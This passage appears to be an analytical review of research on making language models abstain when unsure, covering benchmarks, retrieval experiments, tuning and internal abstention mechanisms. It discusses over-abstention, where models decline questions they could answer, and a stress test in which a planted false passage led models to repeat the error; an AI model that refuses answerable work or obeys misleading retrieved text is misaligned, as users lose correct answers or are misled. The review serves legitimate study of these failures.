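Without that prompt, models in *AbstentionBench* did well on questions whose answers nobody knows but poorly on the other kinds. Even Qwen 2.5 32B, one of the two best models on average, did poorly on false premises, missing context and matters of opinion. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions about things nobody knows, and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions that leave out necessary details. This is probably because an unsolved mystery can be recognized by its topic, as in SelfAware, whereas a medical case with one detail missing looks much like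 a complete one.

A model can abstain and still say something false. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 11 contained false or invented information about related subjects. For example, a model could correctly say that it doesn't know a disease and then describe a similar one incorrectly. A score based only on whether the model abstained would count all 64 replies as successes.

### Errors the model is sure of

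An instruction to abstain when unsure can't remove errors that a model makes with high confidence. In Lin and colleagues' test of popular misconceptions, about two thirds of GPT-3's informative answers were false even with the "helpful" prompt. The training data may repeat a misconception so often that a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

Other methods that rely on a model's doubt can also miss mistakes it makes confidently. If a model states a misconception with 95% confidence, a 90% cut-off lets it through. Sampling ten replies and checking whether they agree doesn't help if all ten contain the same mistake. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a claim in training data can match what a model has learned and still be false.

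Outdated facts can also produce confident errors. In the *AbstentionBench* dataset on outdated facts, higher accuracy on the answerable questions was associated with less abstention on the outdated ones. A model that has learned the old answer well has little basis for abstaining unless the prompt mentions that the fact may have changed.

These cases limit what any wording that relies on the model's own uncertainty can achieve. Catching them requires outside information, such as a current source.

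### Questions with retrieved documents

Many applications search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The instruction is then usually to abstain if the documents don't contain the answer. This works well when the answer is missing, but poorly when a document is wrong.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested the instruction on three small models (Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B). Each question came with five passages. In the "missing" version, all five were on related topics but none contained the answer. In the "misleading" version, one was a genuine passage in which Setiawan had replaced the right answer with a wrong one of the same type. For instance, Setiawan changed the singer Tami Lynn's name to Anne Archer in one passage and left the rest of it unchanged.

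When explicitly told to abstain if the passages lacked enough information, the models answered at most 3% of the questions with missing evidence. They answered 41.6% of the questions with misleading evidence (13.6% to 74.3% across models and datasets). Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason about the evidence before deciding made little difference.

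In one sense the models followed their instructions, which were to use only the passages and to abstain if the information was insufficient. The altered passage contained enough information for an answer, and none of the prompts included an instruction to compare it with the model's own knowledge. The other four passages didn't contain the answer, so a model without its own knowledge of the subject had almost no way to detect the change.

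Setiawan therefore also tried two checks in which the model answered again from memory, without the passages. In the first, the model abstained if a confident answer from memory differed from its answer based on the passages. This cut the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but it also removed many correct answers. The second check used a separate model to test whether any passage contradicted the answer from memory, and it kept more of the correct answers. But it still failed on confident misconceptions, where the model's memory contained the same error as the passage.

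Larger models have also failed when the documents were merely incomplete. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied models including Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They used another model to judge whether the documents contained enough information to answer each question, and its judgements were right for 93% of 115 hand-labelled examples. When the information was insufficient, the models being studied tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained.

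However, the leading models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions that had insufficient documents. Some of these answers came from memory, but many remained after the researchers excluded questions that the models could answer without any documents. A partial document can evidently help a model reach the right answer, so a rule to abstain whenever the documents are insufficient would prevent many correct answers. Setiawan's scoring doesn't measure this loss, because it counts even correct answers as failures when evidence is missing.

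### Long answers

An instruction to say "I don't know" suits a question with one answer, but it doesn't suit a request for a biography. A biography may contain dozens of claims, only some of which the model can get right, and declining the whole request would withhold the correct claims along with the wrong ones.

Becker and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct for biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages. Without any instruction to abstain, the model declined 243 of the requests. In the 257 biographies it did write, Wikipedia still supported only 60.5% of the claims that the researchers could check, or about 24 supported and 15 unsupported claims per biography.

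Even a much more accurate model would face this problem. If each of 24 claims had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole biography would be free of errors only 29% of the time. A model that wrote only when it was certain of every claim would therefore write very little. It would be better to instruct the model to leave out only the uncertain claims, which requires it to judge each claim separately.

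FActScore, the usual score for long answers, is the average share of supported claims per answer. Here it counts a refusal as fully supported, which can hide the difficulty. The same model scored 79.3%, but only 60.5% of the claims in the biographies it wrote were supported.

Conversations that require citations are harder still. Fan and colleagues tested leading models from late 2025 on law, medicine, research and programming, with two follow-up questions per conversation. Outside programming, they checked individual claims, which passed only if the cited source existed and fully supported them. Without web search, the average hallucination rate across the four fields was 60% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. With web search, the rates fell to 30% and 38%.

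The models could have avoided some of these errors by saying they needed to check a source, because the scoring didn't count this as a hallucination. But the prompt asked for cited claims and didn't suggest abstaining, which probably encouraged the models to be specific. Fan and colleagues saw much more abstention when they asked short questions. They also found that errors persisted through a conversation. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without reasoning later repeated about 20% of the incorrect references from its first reply. These results don't measure what an abstention instruction would achieve, but they suggest that it would have to work on individual claims and on every reply.

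### Right answers lost

Cheng and colleagues' results also show the opposite failure, in which the model declines questions it could answer. Their strict rule labelled 45.1% of the TriviaQA questions as known to Llama-2-7b-chat, but with the instruction the model answered only 37.4% of all the questions correctly. Even if every correct answer was to a known question, the model failed to answer at least 17% of the known questions correctly. On Natural Questions, the figure was at least 20%. The model probably abstained on most of these.

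Some benchmarks define this failure more broadly. *HalluLens* counts every refusal to answer a valid question about a real entity as a "false refusal", even if the model would have answered wrongly. A high rate could therefore mean that the model is too cautious or that it sensibly declines questions it would get wrong.

A particularly large loss appeared on logic problems. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models a list of facts and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion was true or false. They then repeated the test with a third option, "Unknown" or "Uncertain", although every problem had a definite answer. Half the problems came from FLD, a set of artificial logic puzzles, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary language.

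The table shows the results. The wrong answers are the remainder, so they include a few unusable replies.

| Model and questions | Right: without option | Right: with option | Wrong: without option | Wrong: with option | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 21.6% | 4.6% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 38.1% | 7.4% | 69.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 23.5% | 7.3% | 38.6% |
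| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 15.8% | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 12.0% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

With the option to abstain, accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points, which Ling and colleagues call "Abstention Inflation". But wrong answers also fell, from about 21% of all questions to 6%, and risk, the share of attempted answers that were wrong, fell from 21% to 9%. If the option didn't change the remaining answers, it removed about 71% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. The difference is an informedness of 0.46, higher than any of the three models achieved on PopQA with the bare instruction.

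The option therefore caused a lot of over-abstention, but the abstentions were far from random. The option would be worthwhile for a user who considers a wrong answer at least 1.35 times as bad as a right answer is good. The exception is GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, where it lost more than 60% of its right answers and had an informedness of only 0.18.

### Does the word "Unknown" matter?

Ling and colleagues argue that the models respond to the presence of an extra option, not to its meaning. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 percentage points. One model generated an explanation that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Two synonyms, "Indeterminate" and "I don't know", had almost the same effect as "Unknown".

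The prompts weaken this argument because, even with the random words, they still included the question of whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined" (or "uncertain" in FOLIO). A model could easily infer that "Cerulean" stood for the third possibility, since the other two options were "True" and "False". Testing whether an extra option is enough by itself would require removing the word "undetermined" as well. Relabelling the three options as A, B and C also made little difference, but the prompt again included the same question.

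### Could the models have answered?

Ling and colleagues next made the models choose between true and false on the problems where they had abstained. The models got about 66% of them right. Guessing would get 50%, so the result is weaker evidence of over-abstention than it looks.

The researchers allow for lucky guesses by assuming that a model either knows an answer for certain or guesses with a 50% chance of being right. If it knows a share *a* of the answers, its accuracy is *a* + (1 − *a*)/2, so an accuracy of 66% means that it knew about 32%. The estimated share ranges from about 5% for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, where accuracy was indistinguishable from guessing, to 67% in the best case. The assumption is crude, since a model may have partial evidence that makes one answer more likely but not certain.

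Even the 32% may be too high, because on the second attempt the models saw their earlier reasoning and a message telling them to pay more attention and that the problem "can be reasoned out". This gave them another chance and revealed that an answer existed. The original results suggest a lower figure. With the option to abstain, the models abstained on 34.5 of every 100 questions and gave 19.8 fewer right answers, so they would have got about 57% of the skipped questions right if their other answers stayed the same. By the same formula, they could answer only about 15% of the skipped questions without guessing.

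"Unknown" is also an ambiguous answer to a logic problem. It can describe the model's own knowledge, as "I don't know" does on a trivia question, or it can mean that the facts don't settle whether the conclusion is true. When the models were asked why they had abstained, their explanations cited the problem rather than their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases. Ling and colleagues see this as a failure of self-knowledge, but the same result would be expected from a model that had mistakenly concluded that the facts were insufficient.

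One of their examples fits this simpler explanation. The facts imply that Jack is human, and that he is either a human or a phone, so the conclusion that he is an iPhone is false. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that nothing forced Jack to be an iPhone and answered "Uncertain". The researchers treat this as a case where the model refuted the conclusion and then abstained anyway. But the model had shown only that Jack might not be an iPhone, because it missed the step that rules it out.

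The models also chose "Unknown" much more often when it was correct. They chose it on 85.1% of a separate set of problems with that label, compared with 34.5% of the problems with a definite answer.

### Was the right answer already there?

To test whether the models had reached the right answer before abstaining, Ling and colleagues had a small language model read the conclusion from the models' written reasoning. Across all problems, the small model failed to find the correct answer in 34.4% of cases without the option to abstain and 37.0% with it, a much smaller change than the fall in accuracy. But on the problems where models abstained, it found the correct answer in 40.6% of the reasoning texts and the opposite answer in 37.4%. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that this difference is indistinguishable from chance, so the test doesn't show that the models usually had the right answer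 and then withheld it.

They also examined the layers of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, with the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into predictions of the next word. Adding the option to answer "Unknown" sharply raised the probability of that answer in the last 8 of 33 layers, especially in the instruction-tuned version. They interpret this as a late override of an answer that the earlier layers had already reached.

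That goes further than the evidence. Ling and colleagues note that the test measured the probability of "Unknown", not whether the middle layers favoured the correct answer. The prompt with the option also told the model when to choose "UNKNOWN", while the other prompt never mentioned the word. The probability of "Unknown" would likely rise near the output whether the model was overriding a correct answer or expressing real uncertainty.

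### Do the results apply to factual questions?

These losses come from reasoning problems. In the same study, Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as a fifth option to ordinary multiple-choice questions on science, medicine, general academic knowledge and logical reasoning. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points on average, and no model abstained on more than 7.4% of the questions in any set.

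The more common failure here was abstaining too little, so the option to abstain left nearly all of the errors in place. GPT-5.4-nano abstained on 2.4% of the general knowledge questions and got about 22% wrong. It abstained on 5.6% of the multiple-choice logic questions and got about 44% wrong.

The difference may come mostly from the prompt wording and the type of problem, rather than from the true/false or multiple-choice format. The true/false prompt mentioned "undetermined" as a possible conclusion, whereas the multiple-choice prompt only added an option to the list. Also, "cannot be determined" is often a legitimate answer to a logic problem, while exam questions nearly always have a correct choice. Turning the exam questions into true/false statements, with the same prompt wording as the logic problems, would help separate these explanations.

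The exact figures also need checking on the public versions of the models. Ling and colleagues used copies hosted by a partner company, and they report that these performed very differently from the public ones.

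## How much depends on model size, instruction tuning and reasoning training?

An abstention instruction works only if the model can tell which questions it can answer and follows the request to abstain from the rest. Under the bare instruction, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered almost none of the PopQA questions. It followed the request but was very poor at choosing which questions to answer. A base model could have the opposite weakness, predicting its own errors well but failing to abstain because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions. Size and training might affect either ability, so a higher abstention rate isn't enough to tell which one has changed.

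Researchers can test whether a model's uncertainty separates its right answers from its wrong ones without telling it to answer only when certain. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) compared base versions of Llama 2, Meta's family of open models, with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. The researchers sampled several answers to each question and calculated how much their meanings varied. On TriviaQA, a random wrong answer scored as more uncertain than a random right one 78% of the time before RLHF and 85% of the time after it, where chance would be 50%. Withholding the most uncertain quarter of the RLHF model's answers raised its accuracy from 84.4% to 92.6%.

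Counting hedge words such as "perhaps" in the RLHF model's replies detected errors barely better than chance (51%). The model's answers therefore contained a good signal of error that its wording didn't reflect. Hedge words were more useful on the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, where they flagged about half, mainly in the RLHF models.

### Instruction tuning

An early test of the second ability comes from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, compared GPT-3 with three tuned versions:

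- SFT learned from sample replies written by people.
- PPO then had further training by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a model that predicts human preferences.
- PPO-ptx had the same training as PPO, mixed with more practice at predicting ordinary text. This is the version the paper calls InstructGPT.

Each model received the TruthfulQA questions, with six sample questions and answers in the prompt. A second prompt added an instruction to avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless "completely certain". The table shows the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. The last column, calculated from the paper's scores, roughly measures abstention.

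| Model | Instruction | True and informative | False | True but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | no | 25.1% | 71.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-3 | yes | 24.2% | 56.2% | 19.6% |
| SFT | no | 27.1% | 48.5% | 24.4% |
| SFT | yes | 20.6% | 14.8% | 64.6% |
| PPO | no | 75.2% | 24.5% | 0.3% |
| PPO | yes | 58.8% | 5.6% | 35.6% |
| PPO-ptx | no | 68.9% | 28.8% | 2.3% |
| PPO-ptx | yes | 31.5% | 39.0% | 29.5% |

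The instruction removed about a fifth of GPT-3's false answers, compared with more than two thirds for SFT and PPO. GPT-3 lost hardly any useful answers, though, so its problem seems to have been acting on the request too rarely, not choosing badly. (The instruction to avoid myths may also have corrected some answers, which these totals can't separate from abstentions.)

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their PPO models tend to be truthful and uninformative under this instruction instead of confidently wrong. That fits PPO but not PPO-ptx, whose false answers rose from 28.8% to 39.0% while its useful answers fell by more than half. When the prompt contained the instruction without the six samples, only 18.5% of PPO-ptx's answers were false. The increase apparently came from combining the instruction with the samples, but the experiment doesn't show why. Automatic graders produced these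 figures and may have misjudged some replies.

*AbstentionBench* provides a newer comparison. It tested Llama 3.1 before and after tuning, as well as Tülu 3, which starts from the same base models and has a public version from each stage of training. The next table shows how often each model abstained when it should have (its recall), without an abstention instruction.

| Model | 8B | 70B | 405B |
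|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 44% | 49% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1, Instruct | 66% | 64% | 68% |
| Tülu 3, after sample replies | 43% | 57% | not tested |
| Tülu 3, after preference training | 53% | 67% | not tested |
| Tülu 3, after training on checkable answers | 51% | 66% | not tested |

Meta's instruction tuning raised recall by 22 points at the smallest size and 15 points at 70B. Each tuned model was compared with its own base model, so the tuning must have caused the change. But instruction tuning recipes vary widely. At 8B, training on sample replies left Tülu's recall one point below the base model's, and the finished Tülu model was 15 points below Meta's version. Tülu's training even included examples from CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's datasets, which should have helped it.

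Tülu's tuning reduced recall on questions that leave out necessary details, with a sharp drop at the first stage. *AbstentionBench* suggests that the training data contained few such questions. A model trained on thousands of complete questions with complete answers may learn to treat every question as complete.

### Does tuning create needless abstention?

Ling and colleagues argue that instruction tuning also causes models to choose "Unknown" on logic problems they could solve. In their tests of Olmo-3-7B, adding the "Unknown" option raised the log-probability of that answer at the final layer by 11.7 in the instruction-tuned version, 5.4 in the base model, and only 0.6 in a version trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. This suggests that not every kind of further training produces the effect. But the base model also responded strongly, and the log-probability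 of one word doesn't show how often a model would choose it.

Their test of Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google, measured actual choices by the base and tuned versions of four model sizes. In the two smallest, E2B and E4B, the tuned version chose "Unknown" more often than the base version on problems with a definite answer. On the artificial logic puzzles, each percentage point of accuracy gained from tuning came with about 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra abstention. The difference in abstention mostly disappeared in the 26B and 31B models, where tuning still improved accuracy.

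Ling and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning causes needless abstention and that increasing model size reduces it. But abstention fell with size only in the tuned models. It rose with size in the base models, so the gap between the two groups closed. Large base models evidently choose "Unknown" fairly often even without instruction tuning.

The tuned models may abstain less partly because they are better at logic. A model that can solve more of the problems has less reason to abstain, and Ling and colleagues found that abstention increased with the number of steps a problem required. Comparing small and large models only on problems that both can solve would help separate needless abstention from abstention due to lack of ability.

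Repeating the test doesn't show whether models abstain because they are unsure, either. When Ling and colleagues ran the problems three more times, models abstained all three times on 66% of the problems they had abstained on before. If models were equally likely to abstain on every problem, the figure would be about 8%. The behaviour is clearly stable, but a model that was unsure about the same hard problems would be just as consistent.

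### Size

The OpenAI experiment is a direct test of how model size affects prompting because it used the same instruction on three sizes of each model. The table shows how many percentage points the instruction added to the share of true but uninformative replies.

| Model | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | −0.2 | +4.7 | +16.3 |
| SFT | +17.2 | +15.7 | +40.2 |
| PPO | −0.4 | +4.4 | +35.3 |
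| PPO-ptx | +6.8 | +8.3 | +27.2 |

The largest model responded most in every row, but those prompts included six sample questions, and the evidence for an effect of size is weaker without them. With the instruction alone, the 6B version of PPO gave such replies 74% of the time and the 175B version 50%. SFT and PPO-ptx also gave more of them at 6B than at 175B. A small model may follow the instruction readily when nothing else is in the prompt, but copy the pattern of the sample questions when they are included.

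The automatic scores for the smallest models may also be unreliable. With the instruction and samples, the 1.3B PPO model scored 78.9% for true and informative answers, higher than any of the 175B models in the earlier table.

On *AbstentionBench*, Meta's tuned model with 405 billion parameters had only two points higher recall than the one with 8 billion. Tülu's recall rose by 15 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters, so the small effect of size may be specific to Meta's training. These tests did not tell models to abstain and mostly used unanswerable questions, so they don't show whether larger models are better at following an instruction to abstain when they don't know a fact.

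*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 6,000 difficult factual questions and told each model that admitting it didn't know was better than giving a wrong answer. Among open models, larger ones knew more facts but weren't consistently better at withholding answers when they didn't know. Since these models differ in training as well as size, the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

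A very small model can also look excellent on one of the benchmark's scores. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest "hallucination rate", 1%, in a 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking. This rate is the share of wrong answers among replies that weren't fully correct, not among replies to all questions. The model must therefore have declined, or only partly answered, nearly every question it couldn't get right.

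*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The models were given competition mathematics problems from the SUM dataset and simpler word problems from UMWP, and some of the problems had been altered so that nobody could solve them. The prompt told the models to make no extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information or was unsolvable.

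| Model | SUM: abstained on unsolvable | SUM: right on solvable | UMWP: abstained on unsolvable | UMWP: right on solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 62% | 31% | 78% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 61% | 80% | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 67% | 82% | 94% |

Within each Qwen family, the larger model abstained more often, by 2 to 16 points. The choice of family mattered more than size, since Qwen3-8B abstained more often than R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, by 10 points on SUM and 30 on UMWP. Accuracy on solvable problems doesn't explain this difference, because Qwen3-8B was less accurate on SUM.

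### Reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. Recall, the share of questions a model should decline that it did decline, fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B to 46% for DeepSeek R1 Distill, and from 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B to 43% for s1.1. The paper summarises this as a 24% drop, which is the average fall in percentage points. In relative terms, the models lost about a third of their appropriate abstentions. Their accuracy on answerable questions rose by 3 and 5 points, so the training had worked as intended.

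The models in each pair share a starting model, so they don't differ in size or original training data, but they were tested differently. The reasoning models could use up to 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to reason before the software forced an answer. For s1.1, the software added the words "Final Answer:", which prompts the model to answer even if it has just identified a missing fact. In the ladder example described earlier, the reasoning appears to break off in the middle of a calculation.

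But cutting the reasoning short can't be the whole explanation. When the developers varied s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens, more reasoning improved accuracy, but it didn't improve abstention on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and reduced abstention on another. They suspect that training which rewards correct answers biases models towards giving definite answers.

The evidence from other models is weaker. Tülu's training on checkable answers, which uses that kind of reward, reduced recall by only one or two points. OpenAI's o1 had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%, but there is no public version of o1 without reasoning training to compare it with. More reasoning had an inconsistent effect on o1. On incomplete science questions, its recall was 63% at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high, while on two sets of mathematics problems it changed by no more than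 three points. The large drops come from two open models and may not occur with every method of reasoning training.

### Do reasoning models recognise problems they can't solve?

A reasoning model might answer an unsolvable problem because it failed to detect the flaw or because it detected the flaw and continued anyway. One of Liu and colleagues' problems is to find the value of [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)], with the operation ⊗ left undefined. In one response, the model identified the missing definition and abstained. In another, it kept returning to the problem's wording, noted at one point that information might be missing, and never reached a conclusion.

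That second kind of failure affects the scores. Liu and colleagues limited responses to 10,000 tokens and separated failures in which the model ran out of tokens from those in which it invented the missing information. They interrupted both kinds of response at several points and asked for an immediate answer. The model could then abstain correctly in more than half of the cases where it had run out of tokens. It could also do so in a notable share of the cases where it had invented information, and larger models did so more often.

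They also asked the models at these points to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many of the explanations were correct. But this request reveals that the problem has a flaw, so a model may have found the flaw only after reading it. Repeated interruptions also give a model several chances to say "I don't know". Repeating the test with solvable problems would show how often the models wrongly abstain or invent flaws.

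Testing a model's activations avoids asking it a leading question. Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell solvable from unsolvable problems using activations recorded during the reasoning. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed and exceeded 80% in most models by the end. The activations therefore contained information about solvability, although the probe may partly detect that the model has been writing about a missing quantity.

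Liu and colleagues describe this as models erring "knowingly", but their own confidence measurements suggest a milder interpretation. When interrupted, models were less confident in "I don't know" on problems where they later failed than on problems where they abstained correctly. They may have considered whether a problem was unsolvable but wrongly judged it more likely to be solvable. *AbstentionBench* similarly found more expressions of uncertainty in models' reasoning than in their final answers. Counting those expressions as abstentions raised recall but lowered precision, so a model that expresses doubt in its reasoning shouldn't always abstain.

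Models sometimes fail to abstain as instructed because they reason for too long. Stopping them earlier can increase abstention without changing the instruction or the model's weights. Liu and colleagues tested Dynasor-CoT, which stops a model once its intermediate answers agree. On SUM, it raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's abstention on unsolvable problems from 21% to 56%, but lowered accuracy on solvable problems from 70% to 63%. On UMWP, where R1-Distill-Qwen-14B already reasoned briefly, it raised abstention by one percentage point.

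All five models had reasoning training, so this experiment can't show what that training changed. A clear request to abstain is often not enough, since even the best model failed to abstain on almost half of the unsolvable SUM problems.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) calls this problem the "detection-to-abstention gap". *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models and found that they reasoned for at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. It proposes rewarding efficient reasoning as a remedy, but the models it trained had only about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Neither paper settles whether the strongest models of late 2026 abstain less because of their reasoning training.

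### How often do current models abstain?

In the SimpleQA results, earlier models differed widely in how often they abstained by default, so an instruction has less room to increase abstention in some models than in others. Default abstention rates for the newest models are hard to find because *AA-Omniscience*, which tests many of them, includes an abstention instruction in its prompt.

The table therefore shows what models do when told to admit ignorance. The shares are calculated from published scores and rounded. The first three rows come from Jackson and colleagues. The GPT-5.5 row comes from an earlier 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking, and the last two rows come from v1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy.

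| Model | Correct | Wrong | Withheld or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon made less than a quarter as many errors. Excluding partly correct replies, about 24% of Fable's answers were wrong, compared with 7% of Gemini's. Gemini is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one.

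These figures also show that, unless the instruction made a model abstain less, it raised Fable's abstention rate by at most 10 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by at most 6. Gemini's 37% might be entirely its default behaviour, or much of it might come from the instruction. Running the same questions without the sentence about admitting ignorance would show how much the instruction contributed.

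## What does the instruction change inside the model?

A language model produces invented and correct dates the same way, by choosing a likely next word. An instruction not to guess adds no facts, and nothing in the prompt identifies which answers would be guesses, so it isn't obvious how the model could follow the instruction.

In *Is telling a model to "not hallucinate" absurd?*, Yoav Goldberg (yoavg, 2024) argued that the instruction could work, though he had first found it silly. He reasoned that a model can follow an instruction only if something in its internal workings reflects the task and the model has learned to connect the request's wording to it. For "don't hallucinate", recalling an answer must differ internally from improvising one. Goldberg presumed that the two use different mechanisms, and pointed to experiments in which researchers could tell from a model's activations whether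 it was "lying" or whether a question was unanswerable. If the difference exists, he argued, fine-tuning can easily teach the model to connect the words to it. He thought developers had probably trained recent commercial models this way, but he had no direct evidence.

Goldberg's argument requires only that the model detect how it is producing an answer, not whether the answer is true. One commenter objected that no adjustment to a purely "syntactic" system can reveal which possible world is the real one, but the argument doesn't depend on the model knowing that.

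### Signals of an unfamiliar subject

The best-known evidence for such an internal difference is in *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper counted a name as known to Google's Gemma 2 models if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active on names like Michael Jordan, and another on altered names like "Michael Joordan" or the film title "20 Angry Men". The same two features distinguished known from unknown names for basketball players, films, cities and songs.

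Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, but when they boosted the unknown-name feature in the chat version, the model declined almost all of 100 test questions. They suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism, much as Goldberg had supposed.

However, a feature that can force a model to abstain may not be what normally makes it abstain. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, found that steering had pushed the unknown-name feature far beyond the values that ordinary questions produce. When they copied its value from a question about an unknown name into a matching question about a known one, only a small fraction of the usual difference in abstention transferred. The same kind of test did detect an effect for a direction linked to refusing instructions, so the method can find such effects. The feature is therefore a good detector of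 unfamiliar names but explains little of the model's normal abstention by itself.

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) looked for a broader signal by comparing questions that differ in one phrase. For example, they replaced *Pride and Prejudice* with an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*, in a question about who wrote it. They also removed "2006" from a question about when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out, which made the question ambiguous. A third set paired harmful requests with harmless ones. For each set, they averaged the activations on each side of 64 pairs and subtracted one average from the other to get an "abstention direction".

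Adding these directions to the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made it abstain more often. Directions from pairs with shared wording had larger effects than directions from unrelated collections of questions, which also differ in topic and style. Each direction also affected the other two kinds of abstention, so the three appear to share a component. Adding the directions also made the model decline questions it should have answered, so this component may reflect a general tendency to decline more than a judgement about a particular question.

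### The margin between answering and abstaining

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a model leans towards answering before it writes a word. At each step, a model gives every token a score, called a logit. They collected the tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as the opening of "I don't know", and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is the score of the strongest answering token minus the score of the strongest abstaining token. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering, and a negative one towards abstaining. The sign of the margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

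They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. One set included questions with no definitive answer, and the other two included questions whose supporting passages lacked the information needed to answer them. They used AUROC to measure how well the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, AUROC averaged 0.811 and ranged from 0.640 to 0.913.

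The margin was still positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The paper focuses on these failures, but the models also made the opposite error, leaning towards abstaining on 32% of the held-out questions they should have answered.

### Early commitment and late correction

To find where the margin comes from, Nguyen and colleagues used the fact that each component of a model adds its output to a running total. The components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLPs, which process the information at each position. The margin is approximately the sum of their contributions, some favouring an answer and others favouring abstention.

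They attached a gate to each component and tuned all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the tuning twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate. Gates on irrelevant components opened or closed with the pressure. A gate that stayed open despite pressure to close marked a component that promotes answering, and one that stayed closed despite pressure to open marked a component that promotes abstention. These components make up the "commit-abstain circuit", which typically contained about 5% of a model's components.

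The components that promote answering tended to come earlier than those that promote abstention. By 60% to 70% of the way through the layers, every model had more than twice as many answering components as abstention components, but by the end the numbers were nearly equal. Even on questions where the model abstained correctly, the margin built up towards answering for the first 80% of the layers and then fell sharply. On unanswerable questions that the model answered, the fall came later and was too small to make it abstain. In one example from Qwen 3.5 4B, the margin ended at +3.25 despite the late push towards abstention. This pattern fits Ling and colleagues' finding that an "Unknown" option has its effect mainly in late layers.

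When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components that promote abstention, the models answered more, but AUROC fell by only 0.03 on average. Removing the components that promote answering lowered it by 0.17. The early components, which promote answering, therefore seem to account for most of the models' ability to tell the two kinds of question apart, while the late ones, which promote abstention, mostly lower the margin.

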